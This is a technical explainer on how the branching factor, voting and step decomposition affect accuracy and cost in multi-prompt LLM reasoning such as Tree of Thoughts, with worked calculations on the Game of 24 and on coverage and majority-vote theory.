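# Branching factor and diversity in multi-prompt LLM reasoning: when more thoughts help and when they only add cost

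## What the branching factor is and what it costs

The simplest way to use a large language model is to ask a question once and take the reply. A program can also call the model many times on the same question, collect several candidate next steps at each point, and continue from the better ones. The branching factor is the number of candidates it generates from one point. A higher branching factor gives the program more to choose from but takes more computation, because each candidate has to be generated and then evaluated. Whether the extra candidates are worth that computation depends on the problem, the model, and how the program chooses among them.

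### Prompts, thoughts and chains

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text that a user or a program sends is the prompt. The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The sampling temperature sets how random that draw is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so ten identical calls return nearly the same reply. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely tokens, so the replies differ more. Any method that repeats a question relies on these differences.

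A thought is a piece of text that serves as one intermediate step towards an answer. It has no fixed size. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a crossword entry, a line of arithmetic and a paragraph-long writing plan. The paper's rule of thumb is that a thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising versions of it (unlike a whole book), yet big enough for the model to judge whether it brings it closer to an answer (unlike a single token). *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) defines a thought more mechanically, as whatever the model writes before it meets a stopping condition, such as a line break or a length limit.

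In a chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps in order in a single reply, then gives the result. Self-consistency samples several independent chains of thought for the same question and returns the most frequent final answer. It is a simple tree that branches only once, at the question, so it cannot compare alternatives for a single step inside a chain. Yao and colleagues also point out that a majority vote only works where the range of possible answers is limited. The vote needs several chains to reach the same answer, which can happen with numbers or multiple-choice letters but not with essays.

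Tree search branches at each step. The program generates several candidates, scores them, and continues from only some. Self-consistency and tree search are both multi-prompt schemes, in which a program makes several model calls for one question. A single-prompt scheme does all its reasoning in one call, including trying and abandoning any options. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, often with checking and backtracking, so these models try and abandon some options within an ordinary call.

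### The Game of 24

Many experiments on branching use one small puzzle. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and has to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so every solution takes three steps. A few lines of code can check a solution. Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

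Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, calculated the size of the tree. At the first step, the player can pick an ordered pair of numbers in 4 × 3 ways and apply any of four operations, which gives 48 options. The second step has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 options and the third has 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, for a total of 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 paths. This is an upper limit, since it assumes four different numbers and treats 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 as separate moves. Counting such pairs once reduces the options to 36, 18 and 6, and the paths to 3,888. An ordinary program can try all of them in a moment, but doing so with a language model that needs at least one call per move would be expensive.

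The figures 48, 24 and 8 are the puzzle's branching factors. Sharon distinguishes the tree of legal moves in the problem from the tree of thoughts that a model writes. If a program requests five first moves, the model can supply at most five of the 48, and fewer if any are duplicates. An experimenter can set k, the number of candidates generated from one partial solution.

### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

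The program starts with a single partial solution, which is just the question. It then repeats three operations.

1. From every partial solution it currently holds, it has the model write k candidate next thoughts, and attaches each to the partial solution it came from.
2. It gives every extended solution a score.
3. It keeps the b solutions with the highest scores and throws the rest away.

After T rounds, the program takes the best remaining candidate and has the model write the final answer. Searching level by level and keeping a fixed number of candidates is called beam search, a method much older than language models. Here b is the beam width and T is the depth. Yao and colleagues set T to 3 and b to 5 for the Game of 24. They also tried a depth-first version on crosswords, where the program follows the most promising entry until some remaining clue looks impossible to fill, then returns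 to the previous position and tries the next candidate. This version doesn't use b and is limited only by a cap of 100 search steps.

The program can get the k candidates by sending the same prompt k times, which gives independent samples, or by making one call that asks for a list of possible next steps. Yao and colleagues prefer independent samples when the space of thoughts is rich, as with paragraph-long plans, because the samples will then differ on their own. They prefer a list when a thought is only a word or a line, because independent samples would often repeat each other, whereas a model writing a list has the earlier items in its context.

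Sharon is less trusting of lists. Training models to be helpful tends to concentrate their output on a few very probable lines of reasoning. A list written in one pass is especially prone to this, so it often varies less in meaning than independent samples would. The two views are partly compatible, because a list can avoid literal duplicates and still contain five versions of one idea. For search, diversity is how much candidates differ in approach or final answer, not in wording. It matters because of coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, which does not rise when candidates repeat the same mistake.

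The evaluator is whatever scores or chooses among the candidates. It may be the same model, another model, a trained scorer or an ordinary program. Tree of Thoughts uses the same model with a different prompt. For the Game of 24, the model labels the numbers left after each candidate step "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to reach 24. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. The program runs this evaluation three times per candidate and combines the results. For creative writing, where a plan is hard to grade by itself, the model compares all five plans and votes for the most promising, and the program collects five such votes.

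Neither kind of evaluator is reliable, and beam search cannot recover a partial solution once the program has dropped it. Increasing k makes it more likely that the candidates include a good step, while increasing b lets a good step survive to the next round even if the evaluator has ranked it third or fourth.

Papers nevertheless call both quantities "branching factor". In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, a survey of prompting schemes, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) define the term in the main text as the number of thoughts generated from a given point, but in an appendix they apply it to b, the number that Tree of Thoughts keeps. The letters also vary between papers. Sharon writes b for the candidates and k for the beam width, the reverse of Yao and colleagues, while *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) and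 *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) both use n for the candidates and k for the beam width. A reader who sees a result for "branching factor 5" therefore has to check which quantity the experimenters changed. Yao and colleagues changed b in their Game of 24 experiments.

### Alternatives and sub-problems

A second, more fundamental ambiguity is the purpose of branching. Besta and colleagues observe that schemes generate several thoughts from one either to sample, in the hope that one result is good, or to decompose the task.

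The branches of a reasoning tree can be alternatives or parts of a problem, and the two look the same when drawn. When a program samples, the branches are alternatives and it needs only one of them. If four of five possible first moves in the Game of 24 are useless, for example, the program can drop them. When it decomposes a problem, each branch is a part of that problem and the answer needs all of them. Skeleton-of-Thought, one of the schemes in the survey, has the model write an outline and then expands each point in a separate call. Another example is sorting a long list of numbers by cutting it into pieces, sorting each piece and merging the results.

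The consequences of adding a branch depend on whether the branches are alternatives or sub-problems. A sixth alternative takes a few more calls, but if it is bad and the evaluator notices, it does no other harm. A sixth sub-problem also needs a correct solution that has to be combined with the others. The question itself determines the sensible number of sub-problems. For example, asking which of two cities has more inhabitants takes two look-ups, and a third would be redundant or irrelevant. The useful number of alternatives is limited instead by how many really different ideas the model can produce and how well the evaluator can tell them apart. Some schemes split a problem and then sample several solutions for each part, which makes a single figure for "the branching factor" nearly meaningless.

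### Counting calls

Suppose first that the program never discards anything. Each partial solution produces k more at every step, so a tree of depth T has k^T leaves, each a complete solution. With k = 5 and T = 3, the model writes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 thoughts to produce 125 complete solutions. At depth 10, the same k gives nearly ten million leaves.

Discarding candidates limits this growth. With k = 5, b = 5 and T = 3, the program generates 5 candidates from the question and keeps them all. It generates 25 from those 5, keeps the best 5, and generates another 25, for a total of 55 generation calls. If it scores every candidate three times, that adds 165 calls and brings the total to 220, not counting one more to write out the answer. A self-consistency vote over ten chains takes 10 calls.

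When k is at least b, the search makes k + (T − 1)bk generations. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same expression as an upper bound for a search whose steps are single tokens, but notes that such counts do not directly measure a model's computation, delay or memory use. When k is smaller than b, the beam takes a few steps to fill. According to a proposition in *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), the number of partial solutions held after t steps is k^t until it reaches b, and then stays at b. With k = 2 and b = 5, a three-step search makes only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 generations.

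The table works out a few settings for a depth of three, with three scorings per candidate in the tree searches.

| Method | Generation calls | Scoring calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over ten chains of thought | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tree search, k = 5, b = 1 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Tree search, k = 5, b = 5 | 55 | 165 | 220 |
| The same, with candidates in lists of five | 11 | 165 | 176 |
| Tree search, k = 10, b = 5 | 110 | 330 | 440 |

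Doubling k doubles the number of calls. If the search kept every candidate, doubling k would multiply the number of leaves by eight. Most of the money goes on scoring, which accounts for three in four calls. When k and b are both 5, the first fifteen scoring calls don't affect the search, because all five first candidates survive whatever their scores. Asking for candidates in lists removes only a fifth of the calls, since every candidate on a list still needs its scores.

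None of these rows gives the cost of the Game of 24 experiment, because Yao and colleagues had the model list next steps there without fixing k. The model followed an example and could list any number of steps. In the similar prompt that Chen and colleagues print, the first example lists eight next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14. One vote takes fewer calls than scoring each candidate separately, because a single call reads all the candidates. The creative-writing search generates five plans and five passages and takes five votes on each set, for 20 calls in all. Yao and colleagues report that this search used about five times as many tokens as one chain of thought and cost about five times as much.

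### From calls to money and time

Calls are a crude unit, since one call may produce a line of arithmetic and another a page. Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. The price of answering one question is the sum, over all calls, of

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Suppose a million input tokens cost 1 dollar, a million output tokens cost 5 dollars, and each of the 220 calls sends 400 tokens and gets 50 back. The search then reads 88,000 tokens and writes 11,000, which costs 8.8 + 5.5 = 14.3 cents. Ten chains of thought, each with the same 400-token prompt and 200 tokens of reasoning, cost 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 cents. The search makes 22 times as many calls and costs about ten times as much. Its largest expense is resending the instructions, examples and steps so far with every call, because the model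 keeps no memory between calls.

The original experiment seems to have had the same expense. Yao and colleagues report that one Game of 24 puzzle cost 74 cents by tree search and 47 cents by a hundred chains of thought, both using GPT-4. Their token counts do not fit those prices. They list 5,500 generated and 1,400 prompt tokens for tree search, fewer of both than the 6,700 and 2,200 they list for the cheaper chains. The prompt count for tree search is probably missing a zero. At 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens, rates that reproduce their other two rows to within a cent, a price of 74 cents implies about 14,000 prompt tokens. Comparing the methods by the printed token counts will therefore make tree search look cheaper than it was.

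Prompt caching reduces this input cost. A model computes intermediate results for every token in a prompt, and a server can store and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Sharon notes that this suits tree search, because every partial solution begins with the same question and siblings share everything but their last thought. Caching is simplest with depth-first search, which keeps extending one text, while a search that jumps between branches needs the server to keep results for several texts at once. Caching does not reduce the cost of the tokens that the model writes. Even if all input were free in the example above, the search would cost 5.5 cents and the ten chains 1 cent.

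Delay depends on how many calls must run one after another, because independent calls can run at the same time. A search can generate all the candidates for a step at once, then score them all at once. Given enough hardware, the 220-call search therefore takes six rounds, one to generate and one to score at each of three steps, and then a final call. Ten chains take one round, though a longer one. Extra breadth therefore costs more money but adds hardly any delay, while each extra level of depth adds delay that more hardware can't remove. Parallel calls can also speed up a single long answer, but they can use many more tokens. For Skeleton-of-Thought, Besta and colleagues cite answers up to 2.69 times as fast, with a token overhead of roughly 60 to 90 times.

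Because these quantities come apart, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose that researchers report four of them separately: the computation spent on generating, on evaluating and on verifying, and the elapsed time. For the computation they give the approximation

total ≈ 2 × P(policy) × T(policy) + 2 × P(eval) × T(eval) + C(verify),

where "policy" is the model that generates, P is a model's number of parameters, T here is the number of tokens it processes, and C(verify) is the cost of outside checks such as running a test program. The formula makes room for an evaluator much smaller than the generator, whose many calls then cost little. From their reading of the literature, Wei and colleagues suggest spending roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the computation on evaluation. A search that puts three calls in four into scoring, with the same model in both roles,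 may well be far above that.

A fair test compares methods at the same number of tokens, calls or dollars. If a tree search beats a single chain of thought after 220 calls, the gain may come from the extra calls rather than the search. Sampling ten or a hundred chains might also have beaten the single chain.

### The claim to test

In their 2024 survey, since revised, Besta and colleagues summarize what was then known about trees. They write that generating more thoughts from each point often leads to more diverse outcomes, which can improve accuracy, but it takes more prompts and so more computation. The best branching factor is hard to find and often depends on the problem. Problems that are easy to decompose may gain less from extra branches than complex ones, which benefit from being split into many varied sub-problems. If a question clearly has two parts, dividing it further doesn't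 help, because the additional branches are redundant or wrong. They add that on some problems one prompt can do better than a scheme that uses possibly hundreds, citing only one method, Algorithm of Thoughts.

The words "often", "can" and "may" in that paragraph are justified, because the survey describes its comparison of tree schemes as qualitative. It draws on papers that used different models on different tasks, including sudoku, school arithmetic, text classification and questions about images. One scheme generated 16 candidates from each of five partial solutions, another sampled between 1 and 40 whole chains, and a third branched three ways. Nobody had held the model and the task fixed while changing the branching factor across all these designs, so a difference between two of the papers could come from the model, the task or some other setting instead of the branching factor.

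The paragraph also switches between the two kinds of branch. It starts with the number of thoughts generated from a point, which covers both alternatives and parts, but its advice on complex problems and two-part questions applies only to parts. It then says that having many sub-problems helps because they give self-consistency enough diversity to work with, although self-consistency votes among alternative answers to one question. A problem can also be both complex and easy to decompose, as with sorting a very long list, which is laborious but easy to split. The survey includes the Game of 24 among problems that "can be simply decomposed in a tree-structured way". By the survey's reasoning, branching should help little on this puzzle, yet it is the one researchers have used most often to demonstrate gains from branching.

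## What theory predicts about extra candidates and extra steps

When a program needs only one good candidate, generating more candidates makes it more likely to get one. Adding steps to a solution creates more chances for error if every step must be right, though an extra step may also make the others easier. Most of the calculations in this section are short enough to do by hand.

### The chance that at least one candidate is right

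Suppose each candidate for a question is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k candidates are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, coverage is 20 per cent for one candidate, 67 per cent for five, 89 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for twenty. A new candidate helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so each adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, the fifth adds 8 and the twentieth adds 0.3, though each takes the same compute. Harder questions need far more candidates. Reaching 95 per cent coverage takes 14 candidates at p = 0.2, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01, and is impossible if the model never produces the right answer.

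The formula applies to one question at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting a test's average accuracy into it overestimates coverage whenever the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model gets half the questions right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average of 0.5 suggests 97 per cent coverage with five candidates, but the true figure is 70 per cent, because some of the extra candidates go to questions the first one already solved. If a test has many questions that the model hardly ever gets right, the share it misses may fall so slowly that each halving takes four times as many candidates as the last.

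Coverage is also an upper limit on accuracy, which a program reaches only if its evaluator picks the right candidate whenever there is one. A few lines of code can do this in the Game of 24, but most questions have no such check, and the simplest substitute is a vote.

### Majority voting

Take a question with two possible answers and five independent votes, each right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three votes are, which happens with probability

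10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6 this is 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.68, which is better than a single call, but for p = 0.4 it is 0.32, which is worse. Adding votes amplifies the model's existing tendency, so the two probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15 with 25 votes, and about 0.98 and 0.02 with 101.

The vote settles faster the further p is from 0.5, as Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. At p = 0.51, even the majority of 101 votes is right only 58 per cent of the time.

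When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half the total. An answer with 34 per cent of the votes loses to a wrong one with 56 per cent, but wins if the remaining 66 per cent are spread over six different wrong answers. With enough votes, accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling.

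They measured the effect on published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, which answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 45 per cent by about 64 samples and hardly improved it after that, while coverage climbed to 88 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the problems had a majority of correct answers, so in more than half of the vote's successes the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered, which can't happen on a question with two options.

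### Easy and hard questions together

A test usually contains both kinds of question, so extra votes help on some and hurt on others. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple version with two possible answers, where a share α of the questions is easy (p above one half) and the rest are hard (p below one half). The table gives an example with 60 per cent easy questions at p = 0.85 and 40 per cent hard ones at p = 0.4.

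| Votes | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.1% |
| No limit | 100.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes, and 25 votes do worse than one. The chance of a correct vote, p, is further from one half on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so the result on the easy questions stabilizes after fewer votes. Beyond seven votes, adding more barely raises accuracy on the easy questions but can still lower it substantially on the hard ones. If p is further from one half on the hard questions, accuracy falls first and then rises, as it did in simulations with p = 0.65 for easy questions and p = 0.1 for hard ones.

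The paper also gives a formula for the best number of votes:

2 × log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ],

where p₁ belongs to the easy questions and p₂ to the hard ones. For the example this comes to 5.2, which agrees with the table. An earlier theorem in the paper, on when accuracy rises and then falls, seems to have its condition on α printed backwards. According to the paper's own recurrence, the share of easy questions has to be above a threshold (0.35 in the example), where the theorem has it below.

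Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a real model, GPT-3.5, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, AVERITEC, the model had to label 500 claims as refuted, supported, disputed or lacking evidence. As the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. More calls raised accuracy on the easy claims and lowered it on the hard ones. The rise and fall remained when the model filtered out answers it judged wrong before the vote. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and fewer questions would be hard in this sense for a stronger model, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong.

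### When candidates resemble each other

All of this assumes that the candidates are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, extra candidates help less. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation r between two candidates' results, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. At r = 0, one result gives no information about the other, and at r = 1, the candidates are always right or wrong together.

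Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this, since people from one household also tend to give similar answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes by language models. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and each pair of results adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The average of k results therefore has the variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

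The effective number of candidates is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the number of independent results that would give the same variance. At r = 0.5, five candidates count as 1.7 independent ones and twenty count as 1.9, and the limit is 1/r = 2 however many are added. At r = 0.1, five count as 3.6 and twenty as 6.9, with a limit of 10.

The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a guide for votes. *Unanimously Bullish*, a 2026 paper on share-price predictions by three language models, gives an exact result for three correlated voters under one assumption about how the correlation arises. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6), the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time at r = 0 and 60.8 per cent at r = 0.5, where the three votes are equivalent to 1.5 effective votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts effective votes into accuracy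 with a normal approximation, which gives 59.9 per cent for 1.5 votes, slightly less than the accuracy of a single voter.

The formula is an even rougher guide to coverage, because coverage also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose there are five candidates with p = 0.2 and r = 0.5. If all five are copies of each other half the time and independent otherwise, coverage is 44 per cent. If p instead varies from occasion to occasion as assumed in *Unanimously Bullish*, coverage is 39 per cent. Using 1.7 candidates in the coverage formula gives 31 per cent. All three figures are far below the 67 per cent for independent candidates, so correlation matters in each case, but r alone does not determine how much.

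A high measured r also doesn't always mean that a model repeats itself. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 in the small model's mathematics answers, but nearly all of it arose because some problems are harder than others. For one fixed problem, the correlation between repeated samples was about 0.001. Separate calls with the same prompt are therefore independent once the question is fixed, and the popularity of the wrong answers limits the accuracy of a vote among them. Candidates that come from one list or share an earlier step are not independent, because each depends on text that the others also depend on.

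Correlation also affects evaluators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models were equivalent to about two independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. At the same correlations, three ratings would be equivalent to 1.1 to 1.5. The second and third scorings that Tree of Thoughts runs on each candidate may therefore add very little.

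### Branching at every step

A tree search applies the coverage formula at each step. Suppose a solution takes three steps, each right with probability 0.6. If one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, a single chain succeeds with probability 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent.

If the program instead generates three candidates for each step and a perfect evaluator picks the one to continue from, a step fails only if all three candidates are wrong. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and the whole search with probability 0.936³ = 82 per cent. The search generates nine thoughts. Three whole chains also take nine thoughts, but with a perfect evaluator at the end they succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.216)³ = 52 per cent. The search does better because it needs only one correct candidate at each step, whereas at least one chain must get all three of its own steps right.

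If the evaluator picks at random, the tree's success rate returns to 21.6 per cent, because a random candidate is right with probability 0.6 however many candidates there are. The table also includes an evaluator that chooses perfectly half of the time and at random otherwise.

| Candidates per step, or whole chains | Tree, perfect evaluator | Tree, halfway evaluator | Tree, random evaluator | Whole chains, perfect evaluator |
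|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 59% | 37% | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 82% | 45% | 22% | 52% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 22% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% | 22% | 91% |

With the halfway evaluator, the tree's success rate can never exceed 51 per cent, and five candidates are enough to get close to that limit. Beyond that point, only a better evaluator would help, not a higher branching factor. The quality of real evaluators varies a lot with the model and task, and Wang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models were still poor at judging their own answers. Similarity between candidates lowers the success rate much as a weak evaluator does. If the three candidates are copies of each other half of the time, the success rate with a perfect evaluator is 45 per cent, the same as with the halfway evaluator and independent candidates.

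The tree and the three whole chains use the same number of calls to generate steps, but the tree also needs calls to score them. Scoring each of the nine candidate steps three times adds 27 calls, for a total of 36. If a program can check final answers without calling the model, as in the Game of 24, the same 36 calls could generate twelve whole chains, at one call per step. At least one of these would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the tree. The tree does better by comparison when solutions are long. With ten steps instead of three, a single chain succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, three chains with a perfect evaluator 1.8 per cent, and the tree 52 per cent.

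The other assumption, that a wrong step cannot be repaired, matters just as much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) analyses a model in which a chain can retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress. Given nine thoughts, such a chain needs any three of its attempts to succeed, which happens 97.5 per cent of the time at p = 0.6. The tree with three candidates per step still succeeds only 82 per cent of the time with nine thoughts, because it always uses three attempts at a step, even when the first one works, whereas the chain moves on as soon as it succeeds. In this model a single chain is the better choice whenever both methods write the same number of tokens.

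Each new token takes more computation when the text before it is longer. A tree keeps its texts shorter, so when this length-dependent work makes up most of the computation, k branches can write about √k times as many tokens as one chain for the same computation. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that, in that case, branching works better than a single chain if each step is very unlikely to succeed, and worse if each step is nearly certain to. For intermediate cases, they conjecture from numerical results that there is only one crossover.

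They assume that a single chain detects every failed step and that earlier failures never cause later errors, which favours the single chain. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which one failure at the start ruins everything after it and the best plan is to spend the whole budget on parallel attempts. Ordinary chains of thought from early models were closer to this second case, while reasoning models, which check their work and backtrack, are closer to the first. In theory, tree search therefore has less of an advantage over a reasoning model than over the models for which Yao and colleagues designed it.

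### Splitting a problem into steps

So far the steps were given, but we can also ask how many steps a problem should have and how many options the model should face at each. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. The model can choose directly, or it can make a series of T smaller choices with m options each, so that m^T = N. For example, three choices among four options each lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible answers.

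The theory also uses the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the model's representations of the inputs vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers can locate any point on it. The prompts for a task may likewise vary in only a few independent directions, even though the model represents them in thousands of dimensions.

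More options cause more errors for two reasons.

- With a fixed number of training examples, each option gets fewer of them, so a new input is further from the nearest example with the same answer. In d dimensions this distance grows as m^(1/d).
- The options have to share the same space, so the regions belonging to different answers lie closer together. The model's output has to change more sharply from one region to the next, by a factor that also grows as m^(1/d).

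The bound on the error is the product of the distance and the sharpness, so it grows as m^(2/d). Crowding matters less in higher dimensions because the options have more room. With d = 2 the bound is proportional to the number of options, while with d = 6 it takes eight times as many options to double it.

A chain is wrong if any of its steps is wrong, so its probability of error is at most the sum of the error probabilities of its steps. The relevant comparison is therefore between N^(2/d) for a direct answer and the sum of m^(2/d) over the steps. The table shows this comparison for 64 answers. The figures are relative errors, all multiplied by a factor that depends on d and the amount of training data, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns.

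| Way of choosing among 64 answers | d = 2 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 64 | 4.0 |
| Two steps with 8 options | 16 | 4.0 |
| Three steps with 4 options | 12 | 4.8 |
| Six steps with 2 options | 12 | 7.6 |
| Three steps with 2, 2 and 16 options | 20 | 5.0 |

At d = 2, splitting the choice into three four-way steps reduces the error from 64 to 12. At d = 6, the same split raises the error from 4 to 4.8, because the direct choice is not much harder than each four-way choice, and all three of those must be correct.

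The last row shows why equal steps are best. When the product of several numbers is fixed, their sum is smallest if they are all equal, so one sixteen-way choice costs more than the two easy steps save. With equal steps, T = ln N / ln m, and the total error is proportional to

(ln N / ln m) × m^(2/d).

This is smallest at m* = e^(d/2), whatever N is, so the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N. For N = 64 and d = 2, the optimum is 2.7 options per step and 4.2 steps, which is why three four-way steps and six two-way steps, on either side of it, do equally well. For d = 6, the optimum is 20 options per step and 1.4 steps, and no whole number of steps does better than a direct answer. Larger tasks do benefit from extra steps at d = 6. With a million possible answers, five equal steps reduce the relative error from 100 for a direct choice to 12.6.

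Nadgir and colleagues then consider two ways to create several routes to the same answer. The first is to duplicate every option, so that each step offers 2m options in m equivalent pairs. They argue that this adds nothing, because the model still has only m different options to choose from. The second, which they call thinking, is to lengthen the chain while keeping m the same. The longer tree has more paths than answers, so more than one option at a step can lead to the right answer, which makes the choice easier. According to the theory, lengthening the chain helps if m is above m*, up to the same best depth of (2/d) ln N, but any lengthening makes matters worse if m is already below m*.

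### Testing the theory of steps

The rule about options has some support from image recognition. Nadgir and colleagues trained a small vision model to sort the same photographs into different numbers of categories. When the categories grouped similar things, the error grew roughly as m^0.31, which corresponds to d = 6.45. They call this close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, though it falls outside that range. When they merged the data set's 100 original classes at random, the number of categories had almost no effect on the error. This fits the theory, which assumes that each category occupies one connected region.

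For reasoning, they built a task in which a list of ten random numbers determines whether the root of a tree is true or false. Each link to a lower node copies or flips the value of the node above. The question names one node at the bottom, and a small language model has to give its value, either directly or by first writing the value of every node on the way down. With the number of bottom nodes fixed, the error was lowest when every level had three options, as predicted. Chains that put all the options in a single step often beat direct answers, although in theory both should be equally difficult. The researchers suspect this is because the model writes a step such as "X1843=0" as several tokens, which already splits the choice.

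A second set of trees had extra levels and several routes to each answer. Longer chains reduced accuracy when there were few options per step and improved it when there were many. The more the chains were lengthened, the more options per step there had to be before the extra length helped, again as predicted. These experiments are the best evidence for the theory because the researchers controlled both m and the depth, but they used tiny models and artificial problems.

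On real problems, they could vary only the length of the answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on the harder MATH-500. They used five versions of the instructions, which ranged from asking for only the important steps to asking the model to explain each step and check it twice. They did the same with DeepSeek-V3 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In most cases, the error was lowest at an intermediate length.

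This evidence is weaker than it may look. The instructions changed what the model wrote as well as how much, and repeated checking is different from dividing a problem into smaller choices. For the AIME, the researchers sorted the problems into four groups and chose the boundaries that gave the clearest signal, but the hardest group still had no clear best length. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not prove a best length exists. Both models are from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

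Finding a best length would not confirm this theory either, because simpler theories also predict one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues discuss an earlier formula by Wu and colleagues, in which the model can go wrong at each of T steps by asking the wrong sub-question or by answering it wrongly. More steps make each sub-question easier to answer but give more chances to ask a wrong one. If the chance of a wrong sub-question is 5 per cent and the chance of a wrong answer is 1/T, the probability of success is 0.95^T × (1 − 1/T)^T. This is 23 per cent for two steps, 26 per cent for four and 21 per cent for ten, so it rises and then falls as in the other theory, even though the formula does not include options or dimensions. Telling the two theories apart on real problems would require measuring N, m and d, which Nadgir and colleagues say is difficult.

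### What the theory of steps assumes

The formula m^(2/d) comes from an upper bound on the error, and the derivation assumes that the model's output changes no more sharply than it has to. Adding up the errors of the steps gives another upper bound. If the real error of direct answers is well below its bound, splitting may gain less than the formula suggests, or nothing. The formula also overstates the error for very small m. A step with only one option cannot go wrong, but the formula gives it a relative error of 1. This makes long chains of easy steps look too error-prone, and these are the cases where the theory favors direct answers over thinking.

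The predicted lengths are too short to take literally. Nadgir and colleagues count every token as a step. For a problem with 10,000 possible answers and d = 2, the best depth would be nine tokens, or fewer with a larger d. The GSM8K solutions in which they measured d were at least 100 tokens long.

They treat d as fixed because it stayed roughly constant as the text got longer in their measurements on Qwen3-32B, but it may still depend on how the reasoning is written. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures a different quantity with the same name, related to how many parameters a model needs to fit a task. When half of the training examples contained wrong reasoning, that quantity rose more than a hundredfold and accuracy fell by about 12 points. The two measures are not interchangeable, but this result is a reason to suspect that the style of a chain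 affects the difficulty of each step.

The theory also assumes the model can already identify plausible next steps, and covers only errors in choosing among them. It therefore excludes open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where there is no small set of acceptable answers. A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), examines how a model could learn the tree and finds that this takes far fewer examples when each step depends only on a short stretch of recent text. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write out the current equation as it solved for x. Models that did this more often were more accurate but also more likely to carry a mistake in the equation into later steps. For such models, the assumption that one wrong step ruins the rest is fairly realistic.

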